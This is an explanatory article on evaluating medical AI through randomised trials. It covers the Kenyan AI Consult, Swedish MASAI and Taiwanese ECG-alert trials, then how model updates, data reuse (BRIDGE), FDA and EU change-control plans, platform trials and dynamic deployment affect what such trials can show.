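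Clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the main period of the first study, clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial measured effectiveness in routine use. The effect might have been larger with coaching.

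The control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some of the clinicians in the control arm had probably used AI Consult during the previous eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool made fewer mistakes even before it alerted them, and the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If those habits lasted, they would have narrowed the gap between the two arms. Agweyu and colleagues also mention that clinicians in the same building could exchange advice, and that Penda's standards were already high.

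Even without these problems, the trial was probably too small. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, the 13% reduction in errors from the first study would reduce failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.74%. With the researchers' own allowance for similarity between patients of the same clinician, a trial would need about 64,000 patients per arm to detect that difference. The real number could be higher, because many failures have other causes, such as an illness that gets worse despite correct treatment. It could be lower if the red alerts mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. The researchers could not have used this calculation, because the trial was already under way when the first study's results came out.

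Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer in primary care. They occurred in 17 patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI arm. Two academics hired by the trial's sponsor estimated that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. At the trial's pace of about 800 patients a week, reaching that number would have taken almost two and a half years.

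Measuring treatment failure may also miss some of the tool's benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose, whom a clinical officer thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but longer follow-up would catch more such benefits, as well as any late harms.

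Enrolling and following up the patients took less time than publishing the results. Enrolment took twelve weeks, from 22 April to 16 July 2025, and the last follow-up calls came soon after. The journal received the paper in December 2025, accepted it in June 2026 and published it that summer, about a year after the last patient enrolled.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI on more than ten times as many people. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard there, or with the help of AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

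The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after a clear result. The interval cancer rate is much closer to patients' health than the number of cancers found at screening, because detecting harmless growths doesn't lower it, but it is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

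In a randomised trial of mammography screening, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not worse by more than a set margin. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which is useful for programmes short of radiologists.

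The reported rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. With so few cases, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the evidence does not establish that AI "cuts" them by 12%, as several headlines claimed. The AI group also reportedly had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which is encouraging but based on even fewer cases.

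The trial also does not settle whether using AI led to overdiagnosis. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening, without more false positives. The medical reference service epocrates gives a sensitivity of 73.8% for standard reading, which implies that standard reading found about 260 cancers and reading with AI about 340. AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, when they might have been harder to treat, and others may be overdiagnosed. If the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers at its next round, earlier detection is the better explanation.

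### Heart alerts and deaths in Taiwan

Only one large trial with death as its main outcome has reported that a medical AI tool reduced deaths. In that trial, published as *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published earlier had focused on deaths.

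The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals. Physicians received a warning when a patient in the alert group had a risk score above a set threshold, as about one in ten did. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, which is about 56 fewer deaths in the alert group if the groups were equal in size. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

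Two details support the result. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk scores (hazard ratio 0.69), as expected if the alert caused it. Those patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, so the alert seems to have changed treatment. But the upper end of the confidence interval is very close to 1, and only a few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result non-significant.

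Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group, a reduction of 93%. These figures come from roughly two deaths in the alert group and 19 in the control group, and few treatments achieve a reduction that large, so the true effect on these deaths is probably much smaller. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

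Because the same physicians treated both groups, contamination could have hidden part of the benefit, while competition for intensive care beds could have exaggerated it. Many of the researchers may also earn money from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which is another reason for a different team to repeat the trial.

No such repeat appears to have been published. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, still lists the Taiwanese trial as its only randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as the main outcome. The nearest comparison is a trial of a different alert, which warns of a weakly pumping heart. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), 4.3% of hospital patients died with the alert and 4.5% without it, and the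 hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The two alerts detect different things, and the second did not lead doctors to order more heart scans (17.1% of patients against 17.3%), so there was little reason to expect fewer deaths, and the result does not contradict the earlier one.

### What made the larger trials possible

| | AI Consult, Kenya | MASAI, Sweden | Heart alerts, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
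| Randomised | 103 clinicians | 105,934 women | 15,965 patients |
| Main outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Interval cancer | Death within 90 days |
| Rate without AI | 2.0% | 0.176% | 4.3% |
| Rate with AI | 2.2% | 0.155% | 3.6% |
| Patients with the outcome | 196 | About 175 | About 630 |
| Relative effect (95% interval) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), adjusted | 0.88 (about 0.65 to 1.18) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |

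A trial's precision depends more on the number of patients who have the outcome than on the number who take part. MASAI had eleven times as many participants as the Kenyan trial but slightly fewer outcomes, and its confidence interval is about as wide. The Taiwanese trial had the most outcomes because hospital patients die far more often than people who visit a primary care clinic or attend screening, and a trial of a sepsis alert would have the same advantage.

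MASAI was able to enrol enough women to study a rare outcome because it ran inside a programme that was already inviting and examining them. Penda also has many patients, with about 400,000 visits a year, but each participant in the Kenyan trial gave written consent and received at least two telephone calls, and experts had to judge every reported failure. Deaths and cancer diagnoses need much less interpretation. If a trial could collect them from existing records, it could more realistically aim for 100,000 primary care patients, at least in countries where those records are reliable.

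The Swedish and Taiwanese teams could also switch the software on or off for each patient, so they avoided the larger samples needed when trials randomise clinicians and the imbalance between clinics that complicated the Kenyan result. Switching by patient was easier because each tool did one task at one moment. AI Consult comments on a whole visit, and clinicians can apply what they learn from it to their next patient.

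A narrow tool also makes it easier to look for an effect in the patients it might help. In Taiwan, the software could score every electrocardiogram in both groups, so the researchers could compare high-risk patients who had alerts with high-risk patients who did not. A similar comparison would be harder to make fairly with AI Consult, because its alerts depend on what the clinician has written, and clinicians who use the tool learn to write notes that avoid them. Researchers could leave out the many simple visits in which the tool had nothing to add by running it silently for the control group and comparing only the visits with red alerts. However, those visits would not be alike in the two groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by selecting visits using information that the clinician doesn't influence, such as the patient's age, temperature and heart rate on arrival.

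## What a trial result is worth after the model is updated

Many researchers object to drug-style trials of medical AI because the software changes before the trials finish. Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial typically takes at least a year to run, and often several years from design to publication, so a model may be out of date by the time researchers show that it works. Even the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which was quick by these standards, came out after newer models had surpassed GPT-4o, the model it tested.

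It is less clear how often companies update clinical tools. Epic took four years to release a second version of its sepsis model. By June 2022, companies had resubmitted improved versions of only eight detection, diagnosis and triage products to the FDA. These examples leave out changes too small to need a new submission.

Medical practice can also change during a trial. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction. Both arms of a randomised trial would go through such a change at the same time, so it would mainly be a problem for a trial that counted sepsis diagnoses. Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial running through the change would face "catastrophic confounding", which therefore seems too strong.

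### Replies to the objection

Many tools in use are locked, meaning they stay the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. Fosset and colleagues describe models that recalibrate in near real time, but few marketed devices seem to work that way. US manufacturers can agree future changes with the FDA in advance, and Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* reports that around 107 devices had such an agreement in 2025. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by the end of that year, so even if all 107 used AI, they would make up 8% of the total. Hospitals can also be slow to switch to a new version. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model seven years after its release, so a three-year trial begun in 2018 would have been useful to all of them.

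Much of the delay can also come after enrolment. In the Kenyan trial, publication took much longer than enrolment, so the result could have been available much sooner. Publishing faster doesn't help when the outcome takes years to appear, as with the interval cancers in the Swedish breast screening trial.

The most important reply is that an update matters only where it changes decisions. If a new version flags the same patients at the same moments and displays the same information, staff have no reason to act differently, and the earlier result still applies. The overlap among the patients flagged by two versions is a much better guide than their overall agreement, which can be misleading. If each version flags 50 of 1,000 patients and no patient is on both lists, the versions still agree on the 900 patients whom neither flags, which is 90% of the total.

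A trial result can also stop holding for a locked model. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. They describe a breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed. A hospital that kept the tested version and threshold would have lost the tested performance, and updating the threshold might have restored it.

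### Naming the version in the estimand

The estimand of a trial is the exact effect it sets out to measure, so for AI it has to specify the version, including the thresholds and prompts. Researchers can choose between two effects:

Effect of version 1 = mean of Y(version 1) − mean of Y(no tool)

Effect of the maintained tool = mean of Y(update rules) − mean of Y(no tool)

Y(update rules) is a patient's outcome when staff have whichever version is in use that day under the update rules. The effect of version 1 is easier to interpret, but a hospital is often buying something closer to the maintained tool.

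Suppose a company updates a sepsis alert twice during a three-year trial. Version 1 covers 40% of the patients and prevents two deaths per 1,000. Version 2 covers another 40% and prevents six, and version 3 covers the last 20% and prevents one. Across the trial, the alert prevents an average of 3.4 deaths per 1,000, but a hospital that installs version 3 and never updates it would prevent only one. For a hospital that accepts later updates, the average is a good forecast only if those updates are, on average, as good as the versions in the trial.

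When a tool will be updated during a trial, the protocol has to state beforehand who may change it, what prompts a change, which tests a new version must pass and when staff go back to the old one. If engineers make changes whenever they see fit, no other hospital can reproduce the intervention. Researchers should also compare the patients treated using each version with control patients from the same months, since death rates may change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Platform trials and dynamic deployment are designs for trials in which the tool changes.

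### Reusing an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BRIDGE, a cheaper way to test updated versions of models that flag high-risk patients for extra care, such as an MRI scan after a mammogram. BRIDGE relies on researchers being able to run the new model on stored data from participants in the old model's trial, which they can't do with a new drug.

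In the main form of the design, the model has flagged everyone in the trial, and chance decides who gets the extra care. The trial measures whether the extra care helps the patients the model selects. It does not measure how doctors respond to a flag, although Nercessian and colleagues say that the same approach can work when researchers randomise access to the AI instead. The steps are:

1. Run the new model on the records of everyone in the earlier trial.
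2. Keep the participants whom both models flag, along with their original random assignment and their outcomes. Leave out those whom only the old model flagged, because the new version would not select them.
3. Enrol and randomise new patients whom only the new model flags.
4. Enrol new patients whom both models flag only if the earlier trial supplied too few.
5. Estimate the effect of the extra care separately in the two groups, then combine the results.

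Let c be the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags. Then:

Overall effect = c × (effect where both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect where only the new model flags)

If both trials need N patients with the same split between arms, and both models flag the same number of people, the second trial has to enrol only N × (1 − c) patients.

Suppose the models agree on 80% of the patients the new one flags, and 10% of flagged patients die without extra care. The researchers want to detect a fall to 7.5%. They need about 2,000 patients per arm, or 4,000 in total, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The earlier trial supplies 3,200, and they enrol the other 800. The table shows a possible result.

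| Group | Patients per arm | Deaths without extra care | Deaths with extra care | Deaths prevented per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag (reused) | 1,600 | 160 | 120 | 25 (5 to 45) |
| Only the new model flags (newly enrolled) | 400 | 40 | 36 | 10 (−31 to 51) |
| All patients the new model flags | 2,000 | 200 | 156 | 22 (4 to 40) |

The overall result favours extra care for the patients the new version selects, but nearly all the evidence comes from the old trial. For the patients the update added, the result is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm.

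The new version may also be worse than the old one. Suppose extra care prevented 25 deaths per 1,000 patients flagged by the old model, and the same rate applied to the patients the new model leaves out. For every 1,000 flagged patients, the update drops 200, among whom extra care would have prevented five deaths, and adds 200, among whom it prevents two. The update therefore leads to three more deaths, even though the new version passed its trial. Nercessian and colleagues note that researchers can also use the earlier data to compare the two versions directly. Patients whom both models flag don't affect this comparison, because they get the same care either way.

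Reusing data also carries over any luck from the earlier trial. Suppose the extra care does nothing, and the first trial's favourable result was a fluke. A completely new trial would have a 2.5% chance of repeating that result, but one that reused 80% of the data would have a chance of more than 40%. This is a realistic concern because a company is more likely to update a tool whose first trial succeeded. It would become more serious if researchers reused the same trial for a third and fourth version.

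### How much real models overlap

Nercessian and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of models in three areas of medicine. For each pair, they took the 5% of cases that the newer model rated as highest risk and counted how many were also in the older model's top 5%.

| Area and data | Newer model | Older model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 130,712 mammograms | Mirai | ImgOnly DL | 46.6% |
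| | Mirai | AI-Density | 2.5% |
| Heart disease, 22,400 electrocardiograms | S4-ECG | ResNet | 49.6% |
| | S4-ECG | SEER | 14.2% |
| Sepsis, 24,683 intensive care patients | GRU-Full | GRU-Dynamic | 64.8% |
| | GRU-Full | LSTM-Full | 52.3% |

Overlap is lowest between models that predict different things. AI-Density estimates how dense a radiologist would judge the breast tissue to be, while Mirai predicts cancer. SEER predicts long-term deaths from heart disease, and S4-ECG predicts serious heart problems within 90 days. All the overlaps are below the 80% in the example above, but a team could cover more of the new model's cases by reusing data from more than one earlier trial. In the sepsis data, 75.2% of the new model's high-risk cases were also in the top 5% of at least one of two older models.

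The sepsis figures count hourly readings rather than patients. Two models could flag the same patient six hours apart and appear to disagree. They could also agree about a particular hour even though one of them had already raised the alarm earlier. Trial designers would have to decide what counts as the same prediction, since an alert that comes six hours later may be much less useful.

Nercessian and colleagues estimated savings only for mammography. In their simulated trial, women whom Mirai flags as high-risk get either an extra MRI scan or ordinary mammography, and the outcome is advanced cancer within three years. They assumed that 2% of high-risk women would develop it and that MRI would reduce that rate by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women, one in five of whom would get the scan. If a trial of ImgOnly DL had already been completed, researchers could reuse 9,503 of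 its records and enrol 10,889 new women. They would then need 1,901 fewer scans, which would save about $2.85 million at $1,500 per scan. If the earlier trial were only half finished, the saving would be half as large.

The design may save much less time than money. Without reuse, researchers would screen about 408,000 women to find 20,392 in the top 5% of risk. With reuse, they need 10,889 new participants, all of them women whom only Mirai flags. These women make up about 2.7% of those screened, so finding enough of them also takes about 408,000 mammograms. The three-year follow-up stays the same length. BRIDGE would speed up a trial that was short of money, staff or MRI scanners, but not one that was waiting for eligible patients to arrive.

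### When the earlier data no longer apply

BRIDGE assumes that a patient from the earlier trial would have had the same care and, on average, the same outcome in the new one. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for testing this, and the table lists its main assumptions with examples of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The patients are similar | More high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, so fewer of them develop it |
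| The outcome is the same | The second trial uses a newer definition of sepsis |
| The extra care is the same | Hospitals have switched to a better or shorter MRI scan |
| The model's inputs are the same | New scanner software changes the images |
| Clinicians respond in the same way | Staff who once acted on most alerts now dismiss them |

Researchers can adjust for some of these changes, for example by comparing only women who do not take tamoxifen, but only if the changes were recorded well. If an earlier trial enrolled few people from minority groups, the new trial will also have too little evidence about them.

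When a trial randomises alerts rather than treatment, the assumption that clinicians still respond as they did in the earlier trial is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose doctors in that trial acted on 60% of alerts, which prevented 12 deaths per 1,000 flagged patients. If they now act on only 30%, the alerts prevent about six, but the reused data still show 12. The newly enrolled patients might not reveal the problem, because a smaller effect among them could also mean that they have less to gain.

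The update itself can cause such a change. If the new version flags twice as many patients, nurses have less time for each one, including those the old version would have flagged. A doctor may also respond differently to a displayed risk of 80% than to one of 15%, even if both are above the threshold. One safeguard would be to enrol a few hundred new patients whom both models flag, even when the formula doesn't require any. That is too few to compare death rates, but enough to detect a fall in the response from 60% to 30%.

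### Why reuse is harder for language models

BRIDGE needs a clear test of whether two models made the same prediction. The test is simple when each model either flags a patient or does not. But two language models will seldom write the same paragraph about a patient, so researchers would have to sort the texts into categories, such as AI Consult's green, yellow and red. Even then, two red alerts about one prescription could recommend different drugs, and the patient's treatment would depend on which alert the clinician followed.

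Narrower categories would capture these differences but leave fewer matches. If a model comments five times per visit, and each comment has an independent 90% chance of being equivalent between the old and new versions, all five will match in only 59% of visits.

Conversations pose a further problem because each message depends on the previous reply. If the old model asked a patient about chest pain and the new one would have asked about breathlessness, the earlier trial has no record of how the patient would have replied. AI Consult has a similar problem because clinicians revise their notes after seeing its alerts. Reusing the earlier trial's data seems more realistic for language models that do one narrow task, such as deciding from a fixed referral letter whether a patient needs an urgent appointment.

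### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers agree on future changes with the FDA through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what these plans contain. The last column of this table is an illustration.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Possible entry for a sepsis alert |
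|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic and the same at every site | Retrain the model once a year on new records |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with set pass marks, and how the company will release the update and inform users | Release the new version only if its sensitivity is at least 80% and its PPV at least 25% |
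| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Retraining could make the alert worse in small hospitals, so test it there separately |

The FDA recommends that a company's plan for updating its device cover a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner and improving performance in a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a sepsis alert into a cancer test. If the company departs from the plan's protocol, it will probably need to submit a new application. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, but recommends that companies discuss them with the agency first and set clear limits on what can change.

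A company that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a predetermined change control plan must use the version from before any changes under the plan. This reduces the risk that small losses add up over successive devices. However, an updated version can become the standard for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

The tests in these plans usually measure technical performance. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document recommends pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and a mechanism to block any update that fails. It does not call for a new trial of patient outcomes, although the forum expects faster updates to lead to better health.

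Two versions of a sepsis alert could both have 80% sensitivity and still flag quite different patients. A plan could set a minimum overlap between the patients each version flags, below which the company would need new evidence about the patients whose care would change. Nercessian and colleagues see BRIDGE as a complement to PCCPs because it can estimate how many new patients a study would need to provide that evidence.

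### The rules in late 2026

The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025 with the same three parts. The plans are optional and the guidance is not binding. A broader version for all medical devices was still a draft in May 2026.

Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it and invited comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 responses with widely differing advice.

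The European Commission proposed similar plans in December 2025 as part of a reform of the EU's medical device rules. A manufacturer would agree the plan with a notified body, an organisation that certifies devices for the EU market. The manufacturer could then make the listed changes without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The proposal would also remove medical devices from the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, according to Medical Device Network. Manufacturers cannot rely on these plans in the EU unless it adopts the reform, which Amand-Eeckhout (2026) listed as legislation in progress in March 2026.

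## Trial designs that let the model change

Even with a method like BRIDGE, researchers have to organise a new study each time a company updates its model. An adaptive platform trial stays open, so researchers can add new versions as they become ready. Fosset and colleagues think this design suits medical AI because its rules allow researchers to change what they are testing.

### How a platform trial works

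A single master protocol sets out which patients can take part, which outcome researchers will compare and how they will analyse it. Researchers randomly assign each new patient to ordinary care or to one of the versions of the model then in the trial. They compare every version with the same ordinary-care group, so a new version does not need its own. At set times they run an interim analysis of the results so far. The protocol states in advance which results would lead them to drop a version, adopt it or keep testing it. A new version can enter once it has passed the safety and accuracy tests the protocol requires.

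Suppose a group of hospitals tests a sepsis alert on patients admitted with a suspected infection. The group enrols 500 patients a month and counts deaths within 30 days. The table shows how many patients enter each arm.

| Months | Ordinary care | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Decision at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1,500 | 1,500 | – | – | Continue, and add version 2 |
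| 7–12 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | Drop version 1, and add version 3 |
| 13–18 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | Adopt version 2 as the new standard |
| 19–24 | – | – | 1,500 | 1,500 | Compare version 3 with version 2 |

By month 12, 240 of the 2,500 patients with version 1 have died, compared with 250 of the 2,500 with ordinary care. The researchers drop version 1 because enrolling more patients is unlikely to make such a small difference convincing. They have not shown that it is useless, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients to about 20 prevented.

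Version 2 does better. By month 18, 135 of its 2,000 patients have died, compared with 180 of the 2,000 who had ordinary care in the same months. That is about 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). Experts can no longer reasonably disagree about whether the alert improves on ordinary care, so the hospitals close the ordinary-care arm and compare version 3 with version 2.

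Sharing a control group slightly reduces the number of patients needed. Separate trials of versions 1 and 2 with the same group sizes would need 9,000 patients, while the platform needs 8,000. The reduction is larger when more versions overlap. The hospitals also have to arrange ethics approval, contracts and data collection only once.

The design requires researchers to know which version each doctor used, which is not always possible with commercial tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, because it had no version number. *Clinical trials for continuously monitored and updated AI systems* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2026) is about trials of tools that companies keep updating.

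The protocol also has to define what counts as a new version. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluates a language-model system that finds clinical trials for patients. It recommends treating any substantive change to the model, prompts, search component, list of trials or matching rules as a new version that needs local testing. But the list of trials changed every week during one evaluation, so the researchers used the latest list for each case and fixed or recorded the other settings. A platform trial could similarly log small changes within an arm and open a new arm for larger ones.

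### Statistical costs

By month 18, only 1,000 patients have had ordinary care alongside version 3. Adding the 2,500 ordinary-care patients from the first year would enlarge the control group, but those patients may not be comparable. In this example, the death rate with ordinary care fell from 10% in the first year to 8% in the second because the hospitals hired more nurses. Suppose version 3 has no effect on deaths, so 80 of its first 1,000 patients die, the same as in the ordinary-care group at the time. With the older controls included, the ordinary-care death rate is 330 in 3,500, or 9.4%, and version 3 appears to prevent 14 deaths per 1,000 patients. Researchers can adjust for the date of admission, but this works only if the improvement over time would have been the same in every arm.

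The problem is worse when a hospital moves everybody to a new version on the same day. Fosset and colleagues suggest using the parametric g-formula here, a method that models how patients' conditions and outcomes develop and then simulates what would have happened if the old version had stayed in use. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the model. If both versions run at the same time and are assigned at random, researchers do not need to model everything else that changed that month.

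Interim analyses raise the risk of a false positive. At month 12, 75 of the 1,000 patients with version 2 have died, compared with 100 of the 1,000 with ordinary care. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the version had no effect, is 0.048. In a trial with one planned analysis, that would be significant at the 5% level. But if researchers test a version with no effect at that level after each of two equal batches of patients, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8%. With ten batches, it is about 19%.

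One common rule for a trial with two planned analyses requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. Under this rule, version 2 stays in the trial at month 12 and succeeds at month 18, when its p-value is 0.008.

Each additional version also raises the chance of a false positive. If a company enters ten useless versions, each with a 2.5% chance of appearing to save lives, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will. Some statisticians see no need to correct for this when the arms test unrelated drugs, because each drug could have had its own trial. That argument is less convincing when one company submits many versions of the same product.

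Checking many subgroups has the same effect. In Fosset and colleagues' hypothetical sepsis trial, a group of patients returns to standard care if an analysis suggests that the alert is harming them, and rejoins after engineers have retrained the model. This protects patients, but some pauses will be false alarms. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 scoping review, describes a similar cycle of interim analysis, update and revalidation, with safeguards against overfitting. It is sensible to judge a retrained version only on patients who enrol afterwards, because it may have been trained on earlier patients' outcomes.

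Telling two good versions apart is the hardest task. Over months 13 to 24, 150 of the 2,500 patients with version 2 die (6.0%), compared with 140 of the 2,500 with version 3 (5.6%). The confidence interval for version 3 relative to version 2 runs from 9 more deaths per 1,000 patients to 17 fewer. To detect a true difference this small, the trial would need about 53,500 patients per arm, which would take nearly 18 years at 500 patients a month.

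Researchers could shorten a trial comparing two versions of a model by running both silently on every patient and randomising only the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of patients, and the whole difference in deaths occurs among these patients, with death rates of 20% under one version and 16% under the other. The trial would then need about 1,440 patients per arm and take just under five years. That is still a long time for software, so hospitals will probably have to choose between similar versions based on accuracy and workload.

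### Shifting patients towards the better version

Platform trials can also use response-adaptive allocation, which shifts the odds of assignment towards the version that is doing better as results come in, so that fewer participants receive worse care.

Suppose 6% of patients die with one version and 8% with another. If 5,000 patients are split equally, 350 die. If 80% of them get the better version, 320 die. However, an unequal split compares the versions less precisely, so the trial would need about 7,800 patients to match the equal split. Hospitals could instead run the equal trial on 5,000 patients and then give the better version to the next 2,800. Compared with that plan, the unequal trial would prevent about 19 deaths rather than 30, assuming it favoured the better version from the start.

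Changing the odds of assignment during a trial can also make equally good versions appear different. Suppose two versions are equally good, and the death rate for all patients falls from 10% to 8% halfway through. The first 2,000 patients are split equally. Version A looks slightly better by chance, so it gets 1,600 of the next 2,000. On average, 8.8% of version A's patients die overall and 9.4% of version B's, only because more of version A's patients arrived after care had improved. Comparing the versions within each period and combining the results removes this error.

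The method also needs outcomes that are known quickly. A trial can adapt to results on 30-day mortality, but a breast screening trial that waits up to two years for interval cancers might finish enrolling before it had any results to adapt to.

### Dynamic deployment

In a platform trial, each version stays much the same while patients are using it. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose letting the system change continuously. They focus mainly on large language models, whereas Fosset and colleagues deal with predictive models with distinct versions.

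Rosenthal and colleagues call the usual approach the linear model of deployment. Developers train a model on past data, freeze its parameters, put it into use and then monitor it. They could update it later, but there are few examples of this in practice. Rosenthal and colleagues give three reasons why this approach suits language models badly:

- Language models can keep learning from new data and users' feedback, and the text in a prompt can change their behaviour even when the parameters are frozen.
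- Results depend on the users and the screen design as well as on the model.
- Hospitals may soon run many models that affect one another, which would make it impractical to test each one alone.

In dynamic deployment, the intervention is the whole system, including the models, their users, the interface, the data flow and the update procedures. After initial training, the system keeps changing in response to feedback from use. Rosenthal and colleagues list many kinds of feedback and many possible changes. The table pairs some of the feedback with changes for an imaginary tool that drafts doctors' notes.

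| Feedback | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Doctors spend longer on each note than before | Rewrite the model's standing instructions so that drafts are shorter |
| Expert reviewers find medicines in the drafts that patients never took | Add an automatic check against the medication list |
| A survey shows that doctors struggle to correct drafts | Train the doctors or redesign the editing screen |
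| A randomised comparison shows that another model leaves out less | Switch models |

The hospital monitors the same signals to see whether the system is working, along with patient outcomes such as readmission within 30 days. Rosenthal and colleagues consider patient outcomes the most important measure, and possibly the hardest to collect. If another AI model reviews the drafts, the hospital has to monitor that model too, because its standards may change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that the reviewing model regularly re-score a fixed set of cases labelled by clinicians, and that clinicians also review new cases.

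Rosenthal and colleagues argue that hospitals do not need to know which part of the system caused a change in results, as long as the system learns from the change. This seems too optimistic. Suppose readmissions rise from 12% to 15% during a bad flu season, and the hospital responds by making the notes longer. In spring, readmissions fall back to 12%. The hospital may conclude that the longer notes worked, and doctors will spend more time reading them for no benefit.

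Rosenthal and colleagues argue that their approach is feasible because early drug trials have for over 30 years used each patient's results to decide the next patient's treatment. This precedent supports response-adaptive allocation better than it supports dynamic deployment, because those trials changed who received which treatment but not the drug itself.

Rosenthal and colleagues do not recommend dynamic deployment for everything. They expect it to help more with unstructured work, such as writing notes, than with reading images. For surgical robots and fully autonomous systems, they think the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits. Hospitals that rent a model from a vendor may be unable to change its parameters.

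### What a trial can show if nobody goes without the system

Rosenthal and colleagues envisage dynamic deployment with or without a control group. With a randomised control group, the causal claim is clear even if the system changes every day. The trial estimates the effect of the maintained tool, as defined earlier, although it can't show which update helped.

Without a control group, researchers can randomise patients between two versions and learn which is better, but not whether either is better than no system. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 patients die with ordinary care. Version 1 raises this to 70, version 2 lowers it to 66, and version 3 lowers it to 63. Each update has fewer deaths than the previous version in a fair randomised trial, but version 3 still results in three more deaths per 1,000 patients than ordinary care.

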